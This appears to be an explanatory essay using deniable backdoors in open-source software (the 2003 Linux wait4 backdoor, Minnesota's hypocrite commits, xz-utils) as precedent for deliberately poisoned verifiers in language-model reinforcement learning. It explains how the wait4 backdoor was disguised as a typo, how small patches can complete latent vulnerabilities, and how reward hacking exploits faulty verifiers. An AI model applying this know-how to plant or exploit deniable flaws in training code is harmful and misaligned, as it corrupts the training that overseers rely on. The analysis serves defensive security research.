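# Deniable backdoors in open-source software as precedent for poisoned verifiers

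## What are deniable backdoors and poisoned verifiers?

A backdoor is a fault deliberately placed in a computer system to give someone access or influence they should not have. A deniable backdoor can plausibly pass for an honest mistake if it is found, because programmers often leave security holes in their code by accident.

Three public cases come from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and propose changes to. In 2003 somebody slipped two lines of code into a copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota knowingly sent faulty changes to the kernel's developers as an experiment on the review process. In 2024 a software developer found a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include.

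A similar problem can arise in machine learning. Developers train language models partly by having a program, called a verifier, score the models' answers, and then reinforcing whatever scores well. A poisoned verifier has been deliberately altered so that training rewards something the verifier's owner does not want. Verifiers already have many accidental faults, so a deliberate one could be mistaken for an accident.

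### How a change reaches users

Programmers write software as text called source code, which a project keeps in a repository along with earlier versions. Someone who wants to change the code writes a patch, a proposed change that may be only a line or two long. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project, accepts or rejects the patch. An accepted patch becomes a commit, an entry in the project's history with a name and a date.

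The Linux kernel does this on a very large scale. According to *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's documentation, a contributor normally posts a patch to a public mailing list, where other developers criticize it. If it passes this review, the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel (networking, for instance) takes it into a separate copy of the code, and from there it goes into a shared test version with everything else in preparation. Every two or three months, the senior maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who started the project, to pull their collected changes into the main copy, or mainline, which only he can do. Developers then spend some weeks fixing problems before the stable release.

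Torvalds cannot read every change to the Linux kernel. A typical release in the 5.x series held about 13,000 changes, and of the more than 9,500 patches in an earlier version, 2.6.38, he chose 112 himself. For the rest he relied on the maintainers below him, who rely in turn on maintainers of smaller areas. The kernel documentation calls this the "chain of trust", and near the top, acceptance of a change depends largely on the reputation of whoever passed it up. The chain does limit how changes can enter the kernel. When a developer asked whether the malicious change of 2003 could have reached a release, Torvalds replied on the kernel mailing list (2003) that it could not. He explained that changes got in through patches emailed to him or through merges from other developers' copies, and that the people who did the merging would not have used the tampered copy.

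Accepted source code must still be built, which means translated into a program a computer can run. Many projects also publish a release archive, a single compressed file with the source code of one version. Distributions such as Debian, which assemble complete Linux systems, can build packages for their users from these archives. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of the xz backdoor existed only in the release archives, although one would expect these to match the repository.

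People can interfere at every one of these steps, and SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, gives a known example for each. At the writing stage, an insider can add malicious code. A contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap used repository access to commit a change that redirected funds. Patient outsiders can get the same access because open-source projects rely on contributions from strangers. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) points out that an attacker can behave like any other contributor and may even persuade a project to make them a maintainer. Attackers can also break into the server that holds the repository, without earning anyone's trust, as they did when they inserted two malicious commits into the programming language PHP. At the build stage, intruders at the software company SolarWinds took over the process and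 added code to each new build. After the build, an attacker can replace the finished file, as one did at the software-testing company Codecov using leaked credentials.

Deniability is most useful when code is being written. A contributor whose patch opened a security hole can say it was a mistake, while an intruder caught tampering with a build server has no innocent explanation. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* notes that malicious code in the repository is more accessible to reviewers than interference with the build. A saboteur who puts code there therefore has to expect people to read it, and has a reason to make it look like a mistake.

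The usual defense against tampering is provenance, the record of who made a change, how it arrived and who approved it. SLSA is largely a set of rules for keeping such records and making them hard to forge. But the specification doesn't cover code quality or organizations that intentionally publish malicious software, and a harmful commit from a trusted maintainer can have a perfect provenance record.

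### What there is to deny

Thomas and Francillon (2018) tried to define these notions precisely in *Backdoors*. They describe a backdoor as having four parts: an input source through which the attacker reaches the system, a trigger that the right input sets off, a payload that then runs, and a privileged state the attacker ends up in, such as an administrator's session. They also distinguish the system the developer intended, the actual system, and the system its users expect. A backdoor exists in the intended and actual systems but not in the one users expect, while an accidental vulnerability exists only in the actual system.

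Sometimes the code alone shows that a backdoor was intentional. If a login routine lets in anyone who types one fixed secret word, somebody wrote that comparison on purpose. Thomas and Francillon examined eleven real-world backdoors and found that none was deniable, because the route from trigger to payload was explicit in all of them. A deniable backdoor looks like a programming error, and they conclude that from a purely technical perspective it is indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability. They separate the two by outside evidence. A fault counts as a deniable backdoor if someone can argue for intent on non-technical grounds, and as an accident if nothing at all suggests intent. A fault planted by a saboteur who leaves no such evidence would therefore be classed as an accident.

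Security specialists also use the word "bugdoor" for a planted fault that looks like an ordinary bug. *Bugdoor vs Backdoor* (Aitel, 2024) contrasts it with the xz backdoor, which used a cryptographic signature to control who could get in. A bugdoor is easier to deny, but anyone who finds it and has the skill can use it, including the saboteur's rivals.

When suspicious code turns up, a suspect can deny that it is harmful, that anyone intended the harm, or that they wrote it. Different evidence bears on each denial.

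Whether code is harmful is mostly a technical question. Analysts read the code, run it and watch what happens, though this can be difficult. In the xz case, for example, Freund found most of the exploit packed inside what looked like test files.

Intent is harder to prove because, as Thomas and Francillon explain, a contributor can admit that a patch opened a hole and still call it carelessness. The Minnesota experiment is unusual because the researchers disclosed their intent in a paper, which LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described when the affair became public in 2021.

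Identifying who inserted a backdoor depends on records that can be false. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, the message that reported the 2003 attempt, listed log entries under a kernel developer's name and added that he "swears up and down that it wasn't him". Thomas and Francillon cite this attempt as one where the version logs identify both the point of insertion and the author. The logs did identify the point of insertion, but for the author they gave only a name, and according to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), the investigation concluded that someone had apparently broken into the server. The Minnesota patches also arrived under false identities, according to the official timeline quoted in Cook (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. In the xz case, Freund thought the committer was more likely to be directly involved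 than to have had their computer broken into, because the same person had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

An attacker may no longer be able to pass off a backdoor as a mistake but still be able to deny planting it. Once someone had unpacked the xz code, nobody could sensibly call it a mistake, so on a strict reading it was hardly a deniable backdoor. It was well disguised until its discovery, and after that only the identity of whoever did it could be disputed. The 2003 change is closer to a deniable backdoor in the strict sense because the code itself could have passed for a typing error, although the break-in used to insert it made that explanation unlikely.

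### How a program marks a model's answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives reward for answers that a program marks as correct. For example, the question might be "What is 17 times 24?" and the stored solution 408.

1. The model answers several times over. Its output involves chance, so the attempts differ. Say it makes four, and one of them ends in 408.
2. A program picks out the final number in each attempt and compares it with the stored solution. The match gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.
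3. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the successful one become more likely and attempts like the others less so.

Then it moves on to the next question. Nobody has to read the answers along the way, which makes the method cheap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe for a model called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

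The program in step 2 is the verifier, which checks a model's answer and returns the reward used in training. For mathematics, it usually compares the answer with a stored solution, as it does here. For coding tasks, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. For subjects with less clear-cut answers, the verifier may be another language model acting as judge.

A verifier works alongside other software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists the jobs involved: parsing the output, extracting the answer, comparing values, running tests, enforcing time limits and deciding whether to award the reward. The reward code consists of the verifier and the tests, parsers and scripts that turn its result into a reward. It is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls the verifier "exact" in mathematics and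 code, but the errors that Gupta and Joshi collect from those two fields cast doubt on that as a general description.

An accidental verifier bug is an unintended fault in this software. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a program that compares answers character by character, and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Rejecting a right answer in this way is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. Ray's examples include a verifier that takes the first number anywhere in a response, and so can pass a response whose conclusion is wrong. Tests can also produce false positives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, observe that code may pass every available test and still go wrong on inputs the tests leave out.

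In the basic form of RLVR that Moya and colleagues analyze, training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts the answer, so an accepted wrong answer earns as much reward as a right one. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking can happen even if no one has sabotaged the verifier.

A poisoned verifier differs from a buggy one in that somebody put the fault there deliberately. It fits awkwardly into Thomas and Francillon's four parts of a backdoor because nobody has to log in or reach an administrator's session. The harm goes into the model, which may run on machines that have never held the reward code. A backdoor can give an attacker access or influence, and a poisoned verifier gives influence.

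### Why intent matters

When developers find a bug, they correct the code and perhaps add a test so that the fault does not return. If the fault was sabotage, they also need to search for others, because the person who planted it may have planted more.

Three hours after Freund's message about xz, Delalande (2024) replied on the same mailing list to ask for extra scrutiny of recent kernel patches that involved the same person. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) records that after the Minnesota affair, the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports kernel development, re-examined all known kernel commits previously accepted from the paper's researchers. The wider re-review covered 435 commits associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *Linux review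 board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported the board's conclusion that none of the buggy code from the experiment had reached the mainline. The search can therefore be a far greater burden than the original fault, and it falls on innocent people too. The kernel developer who called for the re-review had banned the whole university from contributing.

Repairing reward code is a bigger job than repairing other software, because correcting the program doesn't correct a model that has already trained on its verdicts. This is true whether the flaw was an accident or sabotage, but sabotage also requires finding out what else the same person changed.

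### The three cases in outline

| Case | Date | Target | Route in | Reached users? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel attempt | November 2003 | The kernel's wait4 function | Direct edit to a secondary public copy of the source code, outside review | Not in any release (Torvalds), though developers could download the altered copy | A routine file check flagged the change (McVoy) |
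| Minnesota hypocrite commits | Sent August 2020; scandal April 2021 | The Linux kernel and its review process | Patches emailed under false identities (Cook) | No (TechRadar) | The researchers' own paper; a dispute over a later patch brought it wide attention (LWN) |
| xz-utils | Disclosed 29 March 2024 | Remote logins over SSH, by way of the xz compression library | Commits to the repository, plus altered release archives | Some, mostly through pre-release versions of distributions (Freund) | Freund looked into slow logins and errors from a memory-checking tool |

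## What happened in the 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel?

In November 2003, the Linux developers were working towards version 2.6 of the kernel. They kept the master copy of its source code in BitKeeper, a commercial program for recording changes, from a company called BitMover. Some developers disliked BitKeeper's license, so BitMover also published the code through CVS, an older, free system. Somebody got into the server that held the CVS copy and added two lines to one file. Much of the public evidence about the attempt comes from a thread that BitMover's founder, Larry McVoy, started on the kernel mailing list, with messages from 5 and 6 November.

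### Two copies of the kernel

McVoy explained in the thread that an automatic job converted the current BitKeeper code to CVS form on a machine inside BitMover, then copied the updated files to a public server, kernel.bkbits.net. Every night the job also calculated checksums for the public files and for BitMover's internal ones. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, so if two checksums differ, the files do too. If the job found a difference, it emailed BitMover.

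Andy Isaacson (2003), in *Re: attempt to plant a back door in the Linux kernel*, pointed out that changes were copied from BitKeeper to CVS but not back. A change made in CVS could reach Linus Torvalds only if a developer working from the CVS copy sent him a patch that included it.

BitKeeper was also harder to tamper with. Every developer's BitKeeper copy held the complete history, so there were many copies to compare. Torvalds said in the thread that if an intruder altered one of the public BitKeeper copies, his next update to it would fail, because the public copy would contain a change that his private copy lacked. CVS kept everything in one central repository, and its only similar protection was the nightly comparison that BitMover had built around it.

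The conversion program added a number to every entry it wrote in the CVS log, identifying the matching change in BitKeeper. Torvalds's entry of 27 October for the file kernel/exit.c, for example, describes a fix to the way threads end and closes with "Logical change 1.14141". Three entries dated 4 November appeared above it in the log without such a number.

| Time in the log | Change to the file | Message |
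|---|---|---|
| 16:22:47 | 2 lines added | None |
| 16:42:00 | 58 lines removed | None |
| 16:44:19 | 58 lines added | "Oops, I worked on the the wrong file, fixed again." |

All three carried the username of David Miller, a prominent kernel developer. The 58 lines cancelled out, so when McVoy compared the good file with the bad one, only the first two lines differed. To someone skimming the log, it would have looked as if Miller had made a mistake and fixed it. *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt* quotes Torvalds as saying that the history "looked fairly sane".

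### What the two lines did

The intruder added these lines to wait4, a function that any program can call to pause until another program it has started (a child process) finishes:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines look like an error check. A program that calls wait4 passes it options, and the two named here make little sense together, since one selects a particular kind of child process and the other selects every kind. On a quick reading, the lines appear to make wait4 return an invalid-request error code if the caller passes exactly this pair of options and is root, the administrator account that may do anything on the machine.

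In the C programming language, a comparison takes two equals signs and an assignment takes one. The second half of the condition has only one, so it sets the user ID where a reader expects it to check the ID.

1. The computer first compares the caller's options with the pair. In almost every call they differ, and C then skips the rest of the condition, so wait4 behaves as it always did.
2. If a caller has passed exactly that pair, the computer moves on to the second half and sets the caller's user ID to 0, which is root's.
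3. An assignment in C has a value of its own, namely the value assigned. Here that is 0, which C treats as false. Since both halves must be true for the condition to hold, the condition fails.
4. The computer therefore skips the second line, and the apparent error check never runs. The function carries on, and the program that called it is now root.

An attacker could use the backdoor only if they could already run a program on the machine. Miller and Barr wrote, wrongly, that it would have let in a remote user, and one developer in the thread wondered why anybody with access to the code had settled for less than a remote attack. The change is listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2003-1161. The entry, reproduced by Spain's national cybersecurity institute as INCIBE's *CVE-2003-1161* (2003), calls it a backdoor for local users and rates its severity 7.2 out of 10.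 Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* adds that no Debian package ever contained the change. It also describes the change as "temporary in Bitkeeper", but it was never in BitKeeper. McVoy checked Torvalds's BitKeeper copy on the evening of 5 November and did not find it.

### How it came to light

On the morning of 5 November McVoy saw that the nightly comparison had flagged kernel/exit.c. He spent some hours checking whether his own conversion program was at fault, then replaced the file. At 20:45 UTC he told the mailing list that somebody had modified the CVS copy directly. He listed the three log entries, noted the missing numbers and asked whoever was responsible to step forward, but didn't say what the new lines were. "It's not a big deal," he wrote, though annoying for people who used CVS.

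Thirteen minutes later Matthew Dharm, who maintained the kernel's driver for USB storage, asked out of curiosity what the changed lines were. McVoy posted them at 22:23. At 22:33 Zwane Mwaikambo replied, "That looks odd". At 22:48 Chad Kitching asked whether this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel, and at 22:51 Andries Brouwer answered Mwaikambo, "Not if you hope to get root." McVoy agreed at 23:03 and admitted that he had missed the single equals sign.

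Readers took only about 25 minutes to recognize the backdoor, but they had just two lines to read and already knew that somebody had put them there without permission. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer would have done with the same lines in the middle of an ordinary patch. McVoy's reaction is perhaps a better test. He told Lemos (2003), in *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled*, that he had needed five minutes to find the change, and he still took it for a breach of procedure rather than a backdoor. The computer scientist Douglas Jones (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, counted at least two very experienced programmers who saw only slightly odd code. If he meant McVoy and Mwaikambo, the count may be too high, because Mwaikambo explained that evening that he had meant the code looked like fun.

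People then argued about who deserved the credit. Miller and Barr presented the episode as proof of the open-source saying that with many eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. McVoy disagreed. Writing on LWN as lm (2003), in *One attempt thwarted*, he said that hundreds of eyes could have caught the change but hadn't, and that BitMover had caught it because it trained its engineers to be paranoid. He was still annoyed fourteen years later, insisting in *History of exploits* (McVoy, 2017) that "it was my eyes that found it". He is right that BitMover found the altered file, but the comparison flagged it before anyone had read the code and would have flagged any other change too, and it was other people who worked out what the code did.

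### Mistake or sabotage?

Writing for Freedom to Tinker in 2013, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten called the change "a classic backdoor" disguised as innocuous error checking. A reader with only the two lines would have found it harder to tell that the change was deliberate, because typing one equals sign instead of two is among the best-known mistakes in C. The security consultant Ryan Russell told Poulsen (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks*, that the code was "indistinguishable from an accidental bug" unless someone had a reason to go back and see whether it had been properly checked in.

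The check is odd even with the slip corrected, which is some evidence that it was deliberate. The corrected check would reject a pointless but harmless pair of options, and only when root used them, although root is allowed to do everything. Even that rejection would have no effect because, as Kitching noticed, the next line of the original code overwrites the new error code with a different one. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) argues that wait4 has no reason to use the user ID at all, and takes this as clear proof of intent. McVoy told Poulsen that nobody could have written the lines without knowing both Unix and the kernel, since whoever wrote them had to find options that the system would accept together but that programs don't normally combine.

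An accident is hard to believe because several mistakes would have had to coincide and together happen to give an attacker complete control of the machine. No single oddity here rules out an accident, since programmers do write useless checks and put them in the wrong place.

One popular argument, that the parentheses show the attacker knew how to avoid a compiler warning, is weaker than it looks. Tomas Szepe remarked in the thread that the assignment sits inside an extra pair, "to avoid a gcc warning". GCC, the compiler that turns the kernel's source code into a program, can warn about an assignment without parentheses where a condition belongs, according to its manual as quoted in the bug report *-Wparentheses doesn't catch all assignments used as truth value*. Joseph Myers wrote a test for this feature in which `if (a = b)` must produce the warning and `if ((a = b))` must not. Gervase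 Markham, in LWN's *Comments on "An attempt to backdoor the kernel"*, called the parentheses in the wait4 change "strictly unnecessary" and concluded that the attacker must have known their effect on the warning.

One reader made the same claim under Felten's article, and another correctly replied that the parentheses are required. C groups `&&` before `=`, as École Polytechnique's *C Operator Precedence* shows. Without the parentheses, the compiler would join the two halves of the condition first and then try to assign 0 to the result, which C does not allow, so the code would not compile. Anyone who puts an assignment in that position has to wrap it in parentheses, even if they have never thought about warnings.

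With two equals signs, the parentheses would have been optional. Many programmers add them anyway for clarity, and the first half of this condition has an optional pair too. A programmer who put parentheses around both halves out of habit and then dropped an equals sign would have produced exactly this text. The parentheses explain why GCC would have given no warning, but they are not evidence of what the author intended.

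The way the change got in is much stronger evidence of malice than anything in its text. Only BitMover's conversion program was supposed to write to the CVS copy, and these entries hadn't come from it. Changes in CVS never flowed back into BitKeeper, so a developer in a hurry had nothing to gain by making one there. That weakens the innocent explanation one commenter on Felten's article suggested, that a trusted developer working at four in the morning against a deadline might have used their own login to skip the review, as happens in many companies. The entries also bore David Miller's name, and he denied having made them. If he was telling the truth, the writer deliberately forged his name and the apology about the wrong file. McVoy also told Miller and Barr that someone had broken into the server.

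Felten thought the intruder had avoided the approval process so that no reviewer would notice the lines. If so, the intruder could no longer pass them off as a typing error.

This case for sabotage rests partly on trust. Isaacson noted that hardly any evidence about the break-in had become public, and Miller's denial persuaded people because they knew him. A commenter on LWN called it lucky that the intruder had picked such a respected name, and asked whether anyone would have believed a newcomer who had got commit rights a month earlier.

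Nobody has publicly identified the backdoor's author. McVoy (2003), in *kernel.bkbits.net off the air*, announced that he had shut down the server to preserve its disk for forensic work. According to Route Fifty's *Effort to compromise Linux kernel foiled* (2003), the attack seemed to have come from a university computer that a third party had hacked. Torvalds said that the university had cordoned off the machine and would examine it. Route Fifty dates the change to about 2 a.m. on 5 November, hours later than the time in the CVS log. Lemos mentioned a serious security flaw found in CVS that January, but it was unknown whether the intruder had used it. Felten wrote ten years later that many people, including the US National Security Agency, had the skill and the motive, and that without a confession or a leaked document "we'll never know".

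### Could it have reached a release?

Torvalds ruled it out because the people who merged changes would not have used the CVS copy. But he also received patches by email, and some of those could have come from people who did use it. He relied on reading these patches, and said that core files "would definitely get a read-through and need an explanation".

Theodore Ts'o, another senior kernel developer, agreed that the change could not have reached an official release. But he thought a distribution that built its kernel from the CVS copy might have included it.

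McVoy told the list that without the nightly check, CVS users could have sent in a patch containing the change "and compromised Linux". He told Lemos that the change "never got close to the development tree". These statements are compatible if the first describes what might have happened and the second describes what did happen. He also thought that a backdoor in a released kernel would not have lasted, because once people started using it, "some smart kid" would have worked out what was going on.

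Everyone who saw a danger worried that an innocent developer would unknowingly pass the backdoor on. In *An attempt to backdoor the kernel* on LWN, iabervon (2003) described how this could happen. A trusted developer downloads the altered file, does some unrelated work on it, and sends Torvalds a patch that includes the two extra lines among many similar ones. By the time somebody discovers the backdoor, BitMover's next update has overwritten the forged entries, so the records lead no further back than that developer. Another reader objected that a developer who used CVS correctly would not send in other people's changes along with their own.

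The chances of this were small in practice. Lemos reported that the altered file was available for no more than 24 hours, and when McVoy last looked, only about six internet addresses had been using the CVS server. In *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that keeps a list of such attacks, rates the impact as low because the CVS copy was only a mirror. No one knows whether Torvalds would have noticed the lines. He told Miller and Barr that a similar change could be very hard to detect in a project that kept its master copy in CVS, because two lines in five million are "not a sore thumb".

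Ts'o was more concerned that an attacker could submit a backdoor by email, without breaking into a server. The attacker could forge the name of a developer Torvalds trusted and send him a subtle patch that claimed to fix a bug but opened a security hole. Such a small change might well get into the master copy. Ts'o wanted BitKeeper to add digital signatures so that anyone could check who had made a change, and McVoy promised to build them.

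## What did the Minnesota "hypocrite commits" study show?

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the kernel's developers by emailing them patches much like those Ts'o had feared. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, calls such a patch a "hypocrite commit", a small change that seems to improve the code but introduces a worse fault.

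The paper's evidence comes from a live experiment with a few patches and a count of security holes that past contributors had introduced by accident. The experiment made the paper notorious, but later disclosures contradicted much of the paper's account of it. The count is better evidence of how well review works, though it measures only honest mistakes.

### Vulnerabilities with a missing piece

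Many security holes appear only when several conditions hold together. Wu and Lu's main example is the use-after-free, in which a program gives back (frees) a piece of memory and later uses it anyway. By then the computer may have given that memory to another part of the program, so the late use can crash the machine or let an attacker tamper with data. This bug occurs only if something frees the memory, something uses it, and the use comes after the free.

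Wu and Lu call code that meets some but not all of these conditions an "immature vulnerability". It is harmless as it stands, so bug-finding tools may not report it. A later patch can supply the missing condition while fixing a small problem nearby. A reviewer who looks only at the patch sees a sensible fix, because the other conditions are in code the patch doesn't change. The paper gives an unintentional example, CVE-2019-12819, in which a patch that looked like routine clean-up after an error introduced a vulnerability that stayed in the kernel for five years.

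Anybody who did this on purpose could plausibly say it was an accident, because the patch fixes a real problem and experienced developers have made the same kind of mistake.

The authors thought open-source projects were vulnerable because anyone can submit a patch, the code is too complex for reviewers to follow every consequence, and overworked maintainers reject patches that only guard against future problems. Before submitting the paper, they shared their findings with the Linux community. By their account, developers replied that they fix code only when it goes wrong, that review is largely manual and can fail, and that they treat all contributors equally and would not assume some are malicious.

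Wu and Lu also reported more than 6,000 immature use-after-free vulnerabilities in the kernel. These are places their software flagged as candidates, so the number is weak evidence of how many an attacker could have used.

### The field test

According to the paper, the researchers prepared three patches of fewer than five lines each. Each patch fixed a real but minor problem while also completing the conditions for a use-after-free bug. They emailed the patches to kernel developers from a made-up Gmail account and asked for feedback. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the bug, asked for the patch not to go in, and supplied a correct one. They said that maintainers agreed to this in all three cases and that none of the faulty patches became a commit.

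Anyone reading this would conclude that maintainers had approved three patches with security holes. Outsiders could not check, because the researchers had hidden the patches' details to protect the maintainers who had replied.

In April 2021, after the experiment had become a scandal, the researchers got consent from the people in the email threads and published the details. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) describes each of the five patches, which the researchers had sent under two false names.

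| Sent, August 2020 | False name | Planted bug? | First reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | James Bond | No. An ordinary fix, sent from the wrong account | None | The maintainer ignored it, because developers knew by then that the name was false |
| 9th | James Bond | Yes | After 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it. It copied an earlier bad patch |
| 20th | George Acosta | Intended, but the code was valid | After 7 days | The maintainer accepted it |
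| 20th | George Acosta | Yes | After 4½ hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested how to correct it |
| 21st | James Bond | Yes | After 6 days | The maintainer found it incorrect, and the sender apologized |

LWN reached the same count in an article that destinyland quotes at length on the technology site Slashdot, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. LWN adds that maintainers rejected all three patches with real bugs, but not always because of those bugs.

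This is hard to reconcile with the paper, whose authors said they stepped in once a maintainer had approved a faulty patch. No maintainer approved any of the three, and the sender of the 21 August patch admitted the fault only after the maintainer had pointed it out.

The one experimental patch that a maintainer approved added an error message. The paper had presented it as a successful use-after-free, but its authors had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. Their safeguard depended on speaking up between a maintainer's approval and the merge, but they asked about this patch after the maintainer had accepted it, and learned that it was fine. It became a commit and stayed in the kernel's repository until April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, asked for its removal because the name on it was false. The paper's assurance that no bug ever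 became a commit is true, but in this case only because the patch contained no bug.

The claim to have repaired the original problems also looks doubtful. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) quotes a note on Lu's website which said that the experiment "actually fixed three real bugs". But the board found that the sender ignored the reviewer's suggestions on the second patch of 20 August and submitted nothing more in that area.

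The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference, had accepted the paper. The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021) reviewed the disclosures and called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in some cases misleading. It concluded that the experiments did not give convincing evidence for the main claims.

### Did review work?

The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board wrote that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that their review processes "worked as intended". The board's members are senior kernel developers who were judging their own system, and one of them is LWN's editor, so the board's account and LWN's are not independent. But the conference committee agreed that none of the buggy patches got in, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory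 Board findings* (2021) accepted the board's findings with one small addition about an unrelated email address.

"Worked as intended" still gives the review process too much credit. A reviewer who rejects a patch for another reason keeps the bug out but may not have noticed it. Developers may have recognized the 9 August patch partly because they had seen its predecessor, which was well known enough to have inspired a conference talk. A new patch with the same fault might have been accepted more easily.

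The study also used very few patches. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering research on the blog *The Shape of Code*, objected that even the three submissions described in the paper were too few for meaningful statistics. If half of all such patches got through review, three rejections in a row would happen one time in eight. The test therefore can't show either that planting bugs this way is practical, as the paper claims, or that the kernel is safe from it.

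The study does show that reviewers kept the code out without having to decide whether the people behind the patches meant harm. The reviewer who answered George Acosta took him for an obviously junior contributor and spent time teaching him how to do the work properly. James Bond said that his patch of 21 August was incorrect and apologized for bothering people, which is the excuse a deniable backdoor is meant to provide. Developers reviewing his patch of 9 August had already realized that "James Bond" was a false name, but a different maintainer still considered the later patch on its merits and suggested improvements.

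One remedy proposed in the paper was for contributors to promise not to introduce bugs intentionally. The experiment is a good argument against relying on such a promise, because kernel contributors already have to agree to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a legal statement about the work they submit, and the researchers had agreed to it under false names. The paper's other suggestions, such as checking who contributors are and testing patches with better tools, don't depend on a saboteur's honesty.

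### The record of honest mistakes

For the historical part of the study, Wu and Lu looked at kernel vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalog for which they could find both the commit that introduced the fault and the commit that fixed it. Of these, 138 (9.8%) came from minor patches, meaning changes of fewer than 30 lines that added no new features. As far as they knew, nobody had introduced any of the 138 on purpose. They judged that most got past review because the code was complicated, but that 9.4% resulted from carelessness and were quite obvious.

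A collection of this kind shows that small fixes do sometimes open security holes. It can't show how often reviewers stop them, because it contains only the failures. So the authors made a second collection, limited to use-after-free bugs between January 2015 and August 2020. One group consisted of bugs that had made it into the kernel. The other consisted of bugs that maintainers had spotted during review and kept out. From these they calculated what they called the catch rate:

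```
catch rate = NC / (NC + NE)
```

NC is the number of vulnerabilities that maintainers caught in a given period, and NE is the number that evaded them and went into the kernel in the same period.

The baseline catch rate was 56.6%. It fell to 19.4% when the bug involved concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time, so the order of events can differ between runs. A reviewer then has to imagine all the possible orders, and a use-after-free may occur in only a few of them. Three other kinds of complication gave rates between 36% and 42%. Older work makes the low figure for concurrency plausible. Yin and colleagues, whom Wu and Lu cite, studied faulty bug fixes in Linux and other operating systems and found that 39% of fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect.

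The paper describes these rates as upper bounds, because nobody can count the undiscovered bugs that evaded review, and leaving them out raises the apparent catch rate. Suppose reviewers caught 20 bugs and people have since found 30 others in the released code. The catch rate appears to be 20 out of 50, or 40%. If another 30 are still undiscovered, the true rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

This reasoning holds only if the count of caught bugs is complete, which is doubtful. A maintainer may reject a patch without mentioning that it contained a use-after-free, perhaps citing only its style. A colleague may catch the mistake before the patch reaches a public mailing list. Each missed case like these would make the true rate higher. The figures are better read as rough estimates, and the gap between ordinary bugs and concurrency bugs is probably more reliable than either number alone. The true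 gap may be even larger, since Wu and Lu also found that concurrency bugs stayed in the kernel longest before being fixed, so more of them are likely to be missing from the count.

All of these bugs were accidental. Concluding that reviewers would catch only 19.4% of deliberate concurrency bugs requires assuming that sabotage and accidents are equally easy to spot, which the study didn't test. The paper nevertheless presents the formula as an estimate of the chance of catching a hypocrite commit. Sabotage could be harder to catch because a saboteur, unlike an honest programmer, can choose where to put a fault. Wu and Lu add that a saboteur whose patch is blocked can try again with another. But sabotage could also be easier to catch, because a stranger has no reputation to reassure reviewers, and a failed attempt can make the next one harder. After developers realized that the name James Bond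 was fake, one maintainer ignored a genuine fix submitted under it.

### What the data could not settle

Al Viro, a veteran kernel developer, thought the paper had too little evidence to explain why review fails. On 22 April 2021, he replied on the kernel mailing list to Doug Ledford, who had argued that developers should listen to the researchers instead of banning them. Viro agreed that the ban was the wrong reaction, but he complained that Wu and Lu had published summary statistics instead of their raw data and experimental protocol. He called the result advocacy rather than science.

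He objected because he wanted to know how each submission had gone and what the successful ones had in common. Reviewers might, for example, be less careful at certain points in the release cycle or on certain mailing lists. Nobody could test such explanations because the authors had not identified the commits or the emails. He still thought the raw data "might very well be worth looking into".

The disclosure of 27 April partly met this demand by letting people read the threads from the field test. But Viro had assumed there were successful submissions to learn from, and the threads contained no accepted bug to compare with the rejected ones. The catch rates don't help either, because they link missed bugs with features of the code, such as concurrency, and leave out the circumstances of the review that Viro asked about, including how busy the maintainer was and how well they knew the sender.

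### Consent and the ethics exemption

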